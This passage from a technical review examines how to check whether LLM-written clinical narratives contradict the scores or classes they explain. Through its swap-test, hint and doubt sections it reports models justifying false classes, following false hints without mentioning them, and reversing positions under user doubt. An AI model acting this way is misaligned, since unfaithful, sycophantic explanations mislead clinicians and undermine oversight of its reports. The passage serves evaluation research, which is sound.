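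The researchers then compared each model's category with the one its own number implied. The article's text gives agreement of 37.5% to 85.0%, but its table shows a maximum of 85.7%, for GPT-5.

The published minimum of 37.5% is also doubtful. It is based on 40 outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but another table shows that the model gave a number in only 18. In the other 22, it wrongly classified SCORE2 as not applicable. The missing numbers therefore seem to have been counted as disagreements. The last column below excludes them, assuming none was counted as an agreement.

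| Model | Published agreement | Agreement where the model gave a number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.0% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.5% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.5% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.9% | 71% |
| Grok-3 | 67.5% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 58.1% | 58% |

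Across all the models, this lowers the contradiction rate from about one output in three to about one in five. Some of the remaining mismatches may have arisen because the models had to recall the cut-offs and used a different version. The models may also have moved a patient up a category because of something SCORE2 leaves out, such as calcium in the coronary arteries. The European Atherosclerosis Society's *SCORE2 & SCORE2-OP* recommends considering such factors, because relying on thresholds alone can classify patients arbitrarily. A narrative that changes the category because of such a factor should name it, so that the checker can tell a deliberate change from a mistake.

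Ferreira Santos and colleagues also entered the inputs that each model had extracted into a spreadsheet, which calculated the score and the category. Weighted kappa with the expert panel's categories rose from 0.15–0.61 to 0.85–0.90. The models had extracted the inputs almost perfectly, so most of their errors came from calculating the score or assigning the category. Because the spreadsheet replaced both steps, the improvement does not show how much each contributed.

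The notes were short and tidy, and developers have since released newer models. A study of one of these, Claude Opus 4.8, suggests that the problem persists.

### Recalling a score and applying it

The revised Geneva score estimates how likely it is that a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. It gives these points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Surgery or leg fracture in the past month | 2 |
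| Active cancer | 2 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or the lung | 3 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Tenderness over a deep leg vein, with swelling of that leg | 4 |
| Heart rate of 75 to 94, or of 95 or more | 3 or 5 |

A total of 0 to 3 means low probability, 4 to 10 intermediate, and 11 or more high. For example, a 72-year-old with a previous clot and a heart rate of 104 who is coughing up blood scores 1 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 11. Forgetting the point for age would move this patient from high to intermediate.

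Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, first asked Claude Opus 4.8, without naming the score, to assign points to the findings. The model gave the published points in all 20 attempts. They then described all 384 possible patients and asked for a one-word answer of low, intermediate or high. One version of the prompt stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and added that anything unlisted was absent. They ran each version twice.

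| Result | Present and absent findings listed | Only present findings listed |
|---|---|---|
| Category agreed with the score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-probability patients classed as low | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Stated total matched the score | 52.8% (104 of 197) | 91.8% (89 of 97) |

The last row is the most relevant to contradictions. The prompt never told the model to use the Geneva score, so a category that differs from the score is not necessarily a contradiction. But if a response names the score and gives a total of 9 for a patient who scores 11, code can detect the error. Only 294 of the 1,536 responses stated a total that the researchers could check this way, so a developer who wants to recompute scores should require the model to state its inputs and total every time.

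The wrong totals have several possible causes. Under the first wording, 16 of the 93 matched the simplified Geneva score, a different version of the rule. The others could come from missed findings, wrong points or bad addition. Heston and Hwang did not separate these causes, because they compared each total with the patient's true score and not with the points the model had listed. They also never asked the model for the cut-offs, so it may have used the wrong ones.

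### Why knowing the rule is not enough

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can write out a correct algorithm and then fail to follow it. The points of a well-known score are fixed text that a model can learn from many sources. To apply them to a new patient, the model must match each finding to a criterion, ignore absent findings and keep a running total. Language models generate text by association and were not designed to track values step by step. A model that must answer in one word also cannot write out the sum.

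Heston and Hwang think the listed negatives were probably the main cause of the difference between the two wordings. An absent finding neither adds nor subtracts points, but among patients with the same score, those with more absent findings more often received the lower category. In 2% to 3% of comparisons, the model also gave a patient with an extra risk factor a lower category, which cannot happen under any rule that only adds points.

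The type of formula matters as well. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, recalculated models' totals from the components in the same output. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a stroke score that adds whole points, more than 97% of the totals matched exactly for all six models. For EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, five of the six matched in at most 15.8% of cases. That score uses a formula of this form, where each x is an input and each b is a published weight:

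risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The high figure for CHA₂DS₂-VASc is consistent with the Geneva result because Roeschl and colleagues prompted the models to list every component and tested only whether the total followed from the components listed.

Putting the rule in the prompt helps, but it doesn't remove the need for the calculation. In Krohn-Grimberghe's tests on 55 clinical calculators, adding the rule raised the accuracy of one mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong inputs or imprecise arithmetic.

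### Criteria for genetic variants

Some public rules combine yes-or-no criteria instead of points, such as the rule laboratories use to decide whether a genetic variant causes disease. *VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 100 variants, using five criteria from the American guideline. One criterion, BA1, applies to variants with a frequency of at least 5% in some population and is enough by itself to classify a variant as benign. Another, PS1, applies if the variant makes the same change to a protein as a variant already known to cause disease.

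Each model marked every criterion as true or false, chose one of five classes from "benign" to "pathogenic", and gave a short reason. Code worked out the correct answer for each criterion from databases and combined these answers into a reference class. This allows separate checks of the criteria, the class and the reason.

The models identified individual criteria better than they combined them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o scored between 0.78 and 0.88 out of 1 on the criteria. Gemini was the best of the three models at choosing the final class, but it was correct only about half the time. The reasons Gemini and GPT-4o gave still cited the relevant numbers more than 95% of the time.

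Basharat and colleagues compared the models' criteria and classes with the reference, but did not report how often a model's class followed from its own criteria. That rate would measure contradiction directly, and code could calculate it from the same outputs. For example, a reply that marks BA1 as true and chooses "uncertain significance" contradicts itself.

The reference rule has an apparent flaw. It classes a variant that meets PS1 and two weaker criteria for disease as "likely pathogenic", but a variant with strong evidence of disease and no benign evidence as "pathogenic". PS1 is the only strong criterion for disease in the set, so a variant with less evidence could receive the more serious class. When the prompt stated whether PS1 applied, GPT-4o classed about 80% of the "pathogenic" variants as "likely pathogenic". Some of those answers may have been reasonable, and a checker with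 the same flaw would flag correct narratives.

### Extracting with a model and calculating with code

Developers can avoid many of these errors by never asking the language model to calculate. In Roeschl and colleagues' pipeline, the model answers a separate question about each component of a score, and code calculates the score from the answers. Clinical experts wrote the model's instructions, such as to use the latest HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) to decide whether a patient has diabetes.

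The researchers tested it with six models on the records of 255 patients at a German heart centre. They compared the results for three scores with those of an expert panel, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that reads much like kappa:

| Method | Agreement on category (alpha) | Error in the score (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with expert instructions | 0.78 | 0.89 |
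| Model with retrieved literature, then code | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The second method used the same kind of calculation as the pipeline but took its definitions from published papers, so its weaker results probably come from worse extraction. The physicians' figures come from scores in routine records, some of which may have been out of date. They do not show how well doctors would do with time and a calculator.

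In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) also automated writing the calculators. GPT-5.5 wrote code for 55 of them, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, extracted the inputs from each note. The system answered 86.7% of 1,100 cases correctly, compared with 69.5% when a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B gave the answer itself.

Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved an incorrect input. In one, the extractor did not infer high cholesterol from a prescription for atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, which made a heart-risk score one point too low. The other 66 were wrong despite correct inputs. One calculator looked for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found the shorter word inside the longer one, and converted a steroid dose to 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. GPT-5.5 had revised each calculator using eight sample cases, but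 this did not remove every error.

The software should run the calculator automatically rather than leave that choice to the model. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) found that models with access to tools sometimes did not use them, and that Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 33.9% calculation accuracy.

Once code produces the score, it can also insert the verdict into the narrative. The language model still writes the rest of the text, which needs the same checks as the deterioration tool's narrative.

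### Limits of recomputation

A narrative can pass every comparison even if its inputs are wrong. HAS-BLED, a bleeding-risk score, gives a point for hypertension only if systolic blood pressure is above 160 mmHg. Roeschl and colleagues found that models often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. The points then add up to the stated total, although one of them is wrong. To catch this, the checker has to compare the measured blood pressure in the patient's record with the score's definition of hypertension.

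The European guideline assigns some patients, such as those with diabetes or chronic kidney disease, to a category without using SCORE2. A checker that calculated SCORE2 for them could flag a correct narrative, so it should first test whether the score applies.

Rounding can make a correct category look wrong near a cut-off. For a 55-year-old, "10%, high risk" looks like a contradiction because 10% is very high risk, but the unrounded figure may be 9.6%, which is high risk. The checker should use the unrounded figure if the software saved it. Otherwise, it should flag the category only if no number that rounds to 10% falls within it.

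Even the correct cut-off can be uncertain. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the published code for the 55 calculators, and changed the CURB-65 limit for blood urea nitrogen from above 19 to above 20 mg/dL. But the score's usual limit of 7 mmol/L is about 19.6 mg/dL, so a patient at exactly 20 mg/dL earns a point under the usual limit but not under the revised code. If the patient already has two points, that extra point raises the severity from moderate to high. A hospital should have clinicians approve the coded rule and test it with values on and around each limit.

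Most of this check cannot be done for a learned classifier such as the deterioration tool, because no public rule links the patient's data to the probability. Code can confirm that the class follows from the probability and the cut-off, but it can reproduce the probability only by running the classifier again.

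## Testing whether the explanation depends on the classification

A narrative can agree with the displayed class and still give the reader no reason to believe that the class is correct. The language model in the deterioration tool receives the class before it starts writing. If it would have justified "not high risk" just as readily for the same patient, its justification of "high risk" gives the reader no more evidence than the class alone. Agreement checks can pass both texts, because each matches the class the model received.

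*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4. The model's explanation cited a hotel review's positive language both when the prompt labelled the review as genuine and when it labelled the review as fake. Each explanation looks reasonable to a reader who hasn't seen the other.

### The swap test

In a swap test, a tester gives the narrating model the same patient data with the opposite class and compares the new narrative with the original. For the deterioration case, the tester changes "high risk" to "not high risk" but leaves the measurements, the attributions, the probability of 0.34 and the cut-off of 0.20 as they were. The invented narratives below show three possible results:

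| Result | Narrative written for the false class |
|---|---|
| Reports the conflict | "The class is given as not high risk, but 34% is above the 20% cut-off. Please check the class." |
| Changes its reasons | "This patient is not at high risk. Younger age lowers the predicted risk." |
| Defends the false class with the same evidence | "The raised lactate and fast breathing are mild, so this patient is not at high risk." |

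Only the first result is good, though a verdict check would pass the second and third. The second narrative makes a true statement about age, with the correct sign, but omits the two largest contributions. The third uses the findings that would have justified the opposite class.

False classes can also occur in live software. Suppose a hospital lowers its cut-off from 0.40 to 0.20, but one component keeps the old value and labels this patient "not high risk". A narrator that reports conflicts could expose the fault with the first affected patient, but one that justifies any class it is given would hide the fault with a fluent explanation.

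The test is easier for the model if the prompt includes the probability and the cut-off, because the model then only has to compare two numbers. If the prompt includes only the measurements and the class, the model needs clinical judgement, and either class may be defensible for a patient near the cut-off. The tester should therefore choose patients far from the cut-off. The tester should also swap the class in both directions, since a model may flag a class that is falsely reassuring but not one that is falsely alarming. Running the unchanged record twice shows how much the wording varies when the class stays the same.

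The result also depends on the prompt, because a model told only to "explain this class" is following instructions when it defends a wrong one. The tester can run the test first with the hospital's actual prompt, then again with an added line that allows the model to report a conflict. If the model reports conflicts only with the added line, the hospital should change its prompt.

Some models object without such a line. *EVADE* (2025) asked language models to explain every possible label for whether one statement followed from another. A Llama model with about 70 billion parameters sometimes replied that "there are no explanations for why the statement is true".

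### Experiments with false labels

No published study appears to have run this exact test on a clinical narrator. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran the closest experiment, asking five small open models to choose the better of two summaries and explain why. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. They varied only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. They also tried no labels, reversed labels and uninformative badges.

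The explanations changed with the labels even when the verdict stayed the same. In these cases, the wording leaned towards the label in about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's, but in at most 10% for the other three models. For the more susceptible models, an uninformative badge had about as much effect as a label. Because the models differed, a hospital can't assume that a result for one applies to another.

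Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). That is hard to accept because, by their formula, the numerical representations of the two texts would have to point in largely opposite directions, which is unlikely for two explanations of the same pair of summaries.

The labels on the summaries should have had no effect, but a clinical narrator has to take the class into account, so a changed explanation is not enough to fail the swap test. The narrator fails if its explanation supports a class that the rest of the record contradicts.

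People can defend a false label too. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI-written texts, and the researchers then presented the rejected text as their choice. Participants did not notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials, and some justified the choice they had not made. Clinicians who review swapped narratives may be similarly unreliable, so the comparison should use recorded factors, signs and verdicts rather than a reader's impression.

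### PEX: measuring support for a label

Zhao and Daumé turned the same idea into a number. They argue that a faithful explanation can't support both a prediction and its negation. Their measure, PEX (Prediction-EXplanation consistency), is the change in a model's log-odds for its prediction after it reads the explanation:

PEX = log [P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(not a | q)]

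Here q is the question with its data, a is the prediction and e is the explanation. The first term is the log-odds with the explanation and the second is the log-odds without it. Scores above 2 count as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent.

Suppose that a model gives "high risk" a probability of 60% from the patient's data alone. With natural logarithms, three invented narratives would score as follows:

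| Narrative | Probability of "high risk" after reading it | PEX |
|---|---|---|
| "Raised lactate and fast breathing are the main reasons for concern." | 95% | 2.5 |
| "The class reflects the vital signs and blood results." | 60% | 0 |
| "This young patient is stable." | 30% | −1.3 |

The middle narrative does not contradict the classification, but it would fit either class equally well. A verdict check would only return "unclear", while PEX measures how little the narrative supports the classification.

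The measure also has an equivalent form that resembles a swap test. It compares how likely the model is to write the same explanation when the prompt gives the prediction and when it gives the opposite:

log [P(e | q, a) / P(e | q, not a)]

Bayes' rule makes the two forms equal in theory. Zhao and Daumé used the first because the probability of a whole text is harder to estimate and depends on its length.

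Three open models were tested on classifying reviews as genuine or fake, using 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon. After training on the task, the models classified the reviews well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 93% to 94%. But 85.6% of Mistral's explanations scored below 0, as did 75.4% of Llama 2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's.

Those percentages are not contradiction rates, because an explanation that clearly supports a confident model's prediction can still get a negative score. If the probability of the predicted label falls from 99% before the model reads the explanation to 95% after, PEX is about −1.7, although the model still strongly favours that label. The scores also depend on the prompt. The confidence intervals for the rank correlation between pairs of prompt wordings ran from 0.21 to 0.60, so an explanation that passes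 with one wording may fail with another.

Zhao and Daumé next trained the models to write more consistent explanations. They sampled 80 explanations for each training review, ranked them by PEX, and used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred outputs more likely and the others less likely. The average scores rose in every case:

| Model | Hotels, before | Hotels, after | Products, before | Products, after |
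|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | −6.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | −4.4 | −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | −1.7 | 0.1 |

The paper describes these gains as improvements of 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages are misleading for a score that can be negative. The 292.3% is Yi-1.5's rise from 1.3 to 5.1, a gain of 3.8 points, which is smaller than Llama 2's gain of 6.6 points, from −3.9 to 2.7. Three of the six averages remained below 0 after training.

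A model could also raise its PEX score by restating the label. One of the improved explanations begins by saying that the review is truthful, while the earlier version does not. A second experiment suggests that restating the label does not account for all of the improvement. Zhao and Daumé trained "student" models on 10 or 20 examples of a model's predictions and explanations, then tested how well the students predicted its answers to new reviews without seeing any explanations. Students trained on the improved explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 points higher on F1 than those trained on the earlier ones. Restated labels would have given the students no new information, because they already had the predictions.

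PEX requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and the experiments covered only two-class tasks. A hospital whose narrator is a closed model could calculate the score with a separate open model. The score would then measure how much the narrative shifts the open model's probabilities toward the classification. This can help find weak explanations, but it does not show what influenced the narrator.

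### Removing evidence, moving answers and adding hints

Testers can probe a closed model by changing its input and observing its answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

In the first experiment, each model explained its answer in up to five steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. For all three models, a removal was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, although the difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT-5.

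Afolabi and colleagues interpret this to mean that many stated steps probably did not drive the answers. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One of their examples describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A model could use all three clues and still give the same answer without one of them. The corrections are also weak evidence, because the models initially got only 8 to 14 questions wrong. Across all the removals, average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points.

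A similar test for the deterioration tool would be to remove the respiratory rate from the narrator's prompt and check whether the narrative still mentions fast breathing. This would show whether the narrator uses the data it receives, but not whether the classifier needed the respiratory rate.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimated how much each concept in a question affected a model's answer and compared that with how much the explanations implied it mattered. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 had a faithfulness score of 0.50, but the interval was wide (0.18 to 0.77). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. Clinical test results tended to have large effects on the answers, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this.

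In their second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues placed the correct answer at position B in three sample questions to see whether the models would then favour B. The models chose B in only 1% to 2% of the questions where it was wrong, and no explanation mentioned the position. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because an explanation should not mention a cue that had no influence. It does suggest that these models, unlike the small mammography models in the earlier study, were not simply following the answer order.

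The third experiment is the most relevant to the swap test. The researchers added a hint to the question, such as "The correct answer is option B", and made it either true or false. With a true hint, the models chose the correct answer 99% to 100% of the time. False hints had a large effect:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
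| Chose the answer in the false hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Explanations that mentioned the false hint | Almost none | 51% | Almost none |

The models could answer most of these questions correctly, yet they usually adopted a false answer and justified it with the same patient's details. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint more often, but Claude followed false hints about as often as the others. The program that searched for mentions of the hint could have missed subtle ones, so the figures in the last row are minimums.

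Like the hint, the class reaches the narrator as an apparently authoritative statement in the prompt. The hint results therefore suggest that many narrators would fail a swap test. They don't prove it, because a hint in an exam question differs from a record that contains both a class and the probability that contradicts it. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

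### Contradictions in follow-up replies

Some tools let staff ask questions about the explanation. The first explanation may support the "high risk" classification and pass every check. If a nurse then types "He looks fine to me, are you sure?", the model may reply that the patient is probably stable and needs only routine observation. This reply contradicts the classification, which has not changed, but a checker that ran only on the first explanation would miss it.

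*A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* examined this problem using predictions of in-hospital death based on the MIMIC-III patient dataset. The researchers asked models to explain each prediction and state whether they agreed with it, then expressed doubt. Instruction-tuned models often reversed their position. Models with enhanced reasoning were more stable, but still only to a limited degree.

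The pilot also suggests that the models relied heavily on the supplied prediction rather than on the patient's true outcome. The same tendency could explain both replies to the nurse. The first may support the class because the class was in the prompt, and the second may support the nurse's doubt because the nurse had since added it to the prompt.

Tapwal and colleagues found similar instability in their experiment with summaries. After the models judged the summaries under reversed labels, the researchers revealed the original labels. With the ordinary prompt, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries had not changed.

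A checker should therefore treat each reply as a new explanation and compare it with the stored class, not with the previous reply. The blind judge also needs the user's question, because a reply such as "Yes, I agree" doesn't state a class. If the nurse reports a new fact, such as that the lactate sample came from another patient, the model can reasonably say that the prediction may be wrong. It should still state that the displayed class is high risk until the software recalculates it.

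Testers can combine expressions of doubt with the swap test by giving the model the true class for some patients and the false class for others, then expressing the same doubt about both. A model that uses the record should keep the true class and abandon the false one. If it changes the class equally often in both cases, its corrections of the false class show only that it responds to the user's doubt.

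Asking the model why it changed its answer is not a substitute for this test. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers gave six models a task that involved judging authors' ages, then told them the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than the others. Yet the paper concludes that the model that described the bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

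### Evidence that explanations follow the input

These results could suggest that explanations are stories made up to fit the label. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* provides some evidence against this view. It examined explanations from DeepSeek-R1 for more than 100,000 texts, using simple classifiers to identify the five strongest words or phrases on each side of a prediction. The table shows the average share of them that appeared in the explanations, with logistic regression as the simple classifier:

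| Task | Supporting words: prediction right | Supporting words: prediction wrong | Contradicting words: prediction right | Contradicting words: prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of entity | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News topic | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film review | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

The explanations drew on predictive words in the input, and some of those words also affected DeepSeek-R1's own answers. On the news task, removing the contradicting words raised its accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 85.4% after removing random words. Removing the supporting words had a small effect, lowering accuracy to 84.8%.

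The difference between right and wrong predictions is harder to interpret, because the paper is inconsistent about which prediction the words support or contradict. Its method section uses the simple classifier's prediction. If that prediction is right and DeepSeek-R1's label is wrong, words that support DeepSeek-R1's label will often count as contradicting the prediction. A model that only collected evidence for its own label would then produce the same difference. This also weakens the case for treating contradicting words as a warning that a label is wrong.

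The study therefore shows that explanations cite real evidence, but not that this evidence determined the label. The second narrative in the swap example also cited real evidence, the patient's age. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers would have to change the label while keeping the text the same.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful, because the tests only change an input and compare outputs. A model could produce its answers and explanations through different internal processes and still be consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore describe self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

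As evidence, they ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks and got different results. The tests also rest on different assumptions about good behaviour. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), researchers edited a model's explanation to support another label, then asked the question again with the edited explanation in the prompt. If the model switched to the new label, the original explanation counted as faithful. Afolabi and colleagues treated a similar tendency to follow supplied text as a weakness. A model with a strong tendency to do this could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

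Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, which calculates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. If respiratory rate most influenced a model's label but age most influenced its explanation, the score would be low. CC-SHAP gets closer to how the model processes the input, but they still call it a measure of self-consistency.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reply with a practical standard: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including patients with possible heart disease or diabetes. Five other models predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

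gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 76% to 84% is a gain of 33%. The measured gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations contained information about how the models behaved. But explanations from a different model that had given the same answer produced gains only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower, so most of that information was not unique to the model.

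Mayne and colleagues also found that about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a vehicle and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians, the model chose to swerve. They acknowledge that an average gain can't rule out failures like this in individual cases.

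Their standard is still based on outputs, so it does not refute Parcalabescu and Frank's argument about internal processes, but it shows that explanations can be useful even if that dispute is unresolved. The dispute matters most when one model both classifies and explains, because a consistent explanation may still omit the real reason for the label. In the deterioration tool, the narrator did not compute the 0.34, so even a complete account of its internal processes would not explain the prediction. The swap test checks only whether the narrator's output will alert staff when the class and the rest of the record disagree.

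## Measuring the checker's misses and false alarms

A checker can miss a contradiction or raise a false alarm by flagging a narrative that agrees with the computed output. A hospital can measure how often each error happens only by running the checker on narratives whose correct labels are already known.

### Building the test set

The test set needs three groups of narratives. *Clean* narratives contain no contradictions and show how often the checker raises false alarms. Narratives with *planted* contradictions, which the tester inserts, show which types the checker misses. Narratives with *natural* contradictions, which the narrating model produced itself, show whether the results hold in practice. *OptArgus* (2026), which detects errors in optimisation models written by language models, uses the same three groups.

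The clean narratives should come from the hospital's own narrating model and include wording that might confuse a checker, such as "not at low risk". About 300 is a sensible minimum. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the chance of all 300 passing without a flag would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 passes would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

The tester plants a contradiction by changing one thing in a clean narrative: the verdict, the recommended action, a value, the direction of a factor, the degree of certainty or the order of the factors. Some changes should be explicit ("low risk") and others implied ("stable"). The tester should also keep the original in the test set, because a checker that flags both versions has not detected the change. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of planted errors, says researchers use them because natural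 errors are infrequent, unpredictable, expensive to label and different from model to model.

An intermediate option, which Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call "semi-natural", is to create conditions that make mistakes likely and let the model make them. For the deterioration tool, that could mean leaving the cut-off out of the prompt or choosing patients with surprising attributions. The errors are genuine but more frequent than in normal use, so their rate can't be used to estimate how common contradictions normally are.

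Two clinicians should label the natural narratives separately. Each first reads only the narrative and records the class and action it implies, because a clinician who already knows that the computed class is "high risk" might read "stable" as compatible with it. They then receive the record, which includes the attributions they need to spot a reversed factor. They should not know which narratives the checker flagged. A third clinician can settle disagreements, and texts that remain ambiguous should keep the label "unclear".

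Agreeing on the type of error may be harder than agreeing that there is one. *OptArgus* labelled each of its 6,292 natural outputs only as a whole, partly because one output can contain several interacting errors and similar error subtypes are hard to tell apart.

Natural contradictions may also take a long time to find. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers and found 20 (1.7%) that made false statements about the paper under review. If contradictions were equally common in clinical narratives, the clinicians would have to read about 2,900 narratives to find 50.

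### Reporting results by type

A single miss rate can hide a serious weakness. In this invented example, the tester planted 60 contradictions of each of three types:

| Planted contradiction | Flagged | Missed | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 59 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommended action | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Direction of a factor | 57 | 3 | 0 |

Among readable texts, the checker missed 8 of 169 contradictions (5%). For recommended actions, it missed 5 of 50 (10%). If the software also shows staff the unreadable texts without a warning, 15 of the 60 wrong recommendations get through (25%). Unreadable texts therefore need their own column here too.

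### How many flags are real

The extractor that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested missed none of 60 faulty narratives and flagged 1 of 53 correct ones, a measured false-alarm rate of 1.9%. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 4.9%.

The share of flags that are real also depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 narratives a month:

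| | 1% contradictory | 5% contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory narratives | 100 | 500 |
| Real flags, with no misses | 100 | 500 |
| Real flags, with 5% missed | 95 | 475 |
| False flags | 187 | 179 |
| Share of flags that are real | 34–35% | 73–74% |

The same checker looks unreliable in one hospital and useful in another, depending on how common contradictions are. If 1% of explanations contradict their classifications, staff receive about ten flags a day, of which three are real. At 5%, they receive about 23, of which 17 are real. If each flag takes five minutes to review, staff spend about 24 hours a month on flags at the first hospital and 57 at the second. About two-thirds of the first hospital's review time goes to false alarms, and reviewers who find that most flags are false may start to dismiss them.

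These figures are uncertain mainly because the false-alarm rate was measured on only 53 correct narratives, so its 95% upper bound is about 8.6%. At that rate, if 1% of narratives were contradictory, the hospital would get about 855 false flags a month, and only one flag in ten would be real. A rate that high is plausible, since Van den Bulck and colleagues found mistakes in 6 of the 100 extractions they checked by hand. For half the flags to be real at 1% prevalence, the false-alarm rate has to be about 1%. A hospital that expects few contradictions should therefore test many correct narratives.

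Reviewing only flagged narratives can't reveal misses, so clinicians also need to read some unflagged ones. In the 1% case, the checker leaves 9,713 narratives unflagged. Suppose clinicians read 500 of these at random and find no contradictions. The upper bound on the contradiction rate among unflagged narratives is then 0.6%, which allows for up to 58 missed contradictions in addition to the 100 the checker caught, or a miss rate of up to 37%. A sample of this size can expose a very poor checker, but measuring the miss rate with planted contradictions takes much less work.

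### Estimating how common contradictions are

The share of narratives flagged is a poor estimate of how many are contradictory. In the 1% case, the checker flags 2.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

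The estimate is accurate only if the error rates used to calculate it are accurate. With a flag rate of 2.87%, a false-alarm rate of 1.89% and no misses, the estimate is the correct 1.0%. But if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, the estimate would be negative, meaning false alarms alone could account for every flag.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a poor checker makes the correction unstable. If a checker misses 40% of contradictions and flags 40% of clean narratives, the correction divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of five points in the estimate.

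The same paper points out that reusing these error rates for another model's text assumes that the checker performs equally well on text from both models. The mammography results make that doubtful, because Nam and colleagues' matching program and their language-model judge agreed on 93.5% of MedGemma's BI-RADS explanations but only 58% of Lingshu's. A hospital that changes the model that writes its explanations should validate the checker again.

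### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

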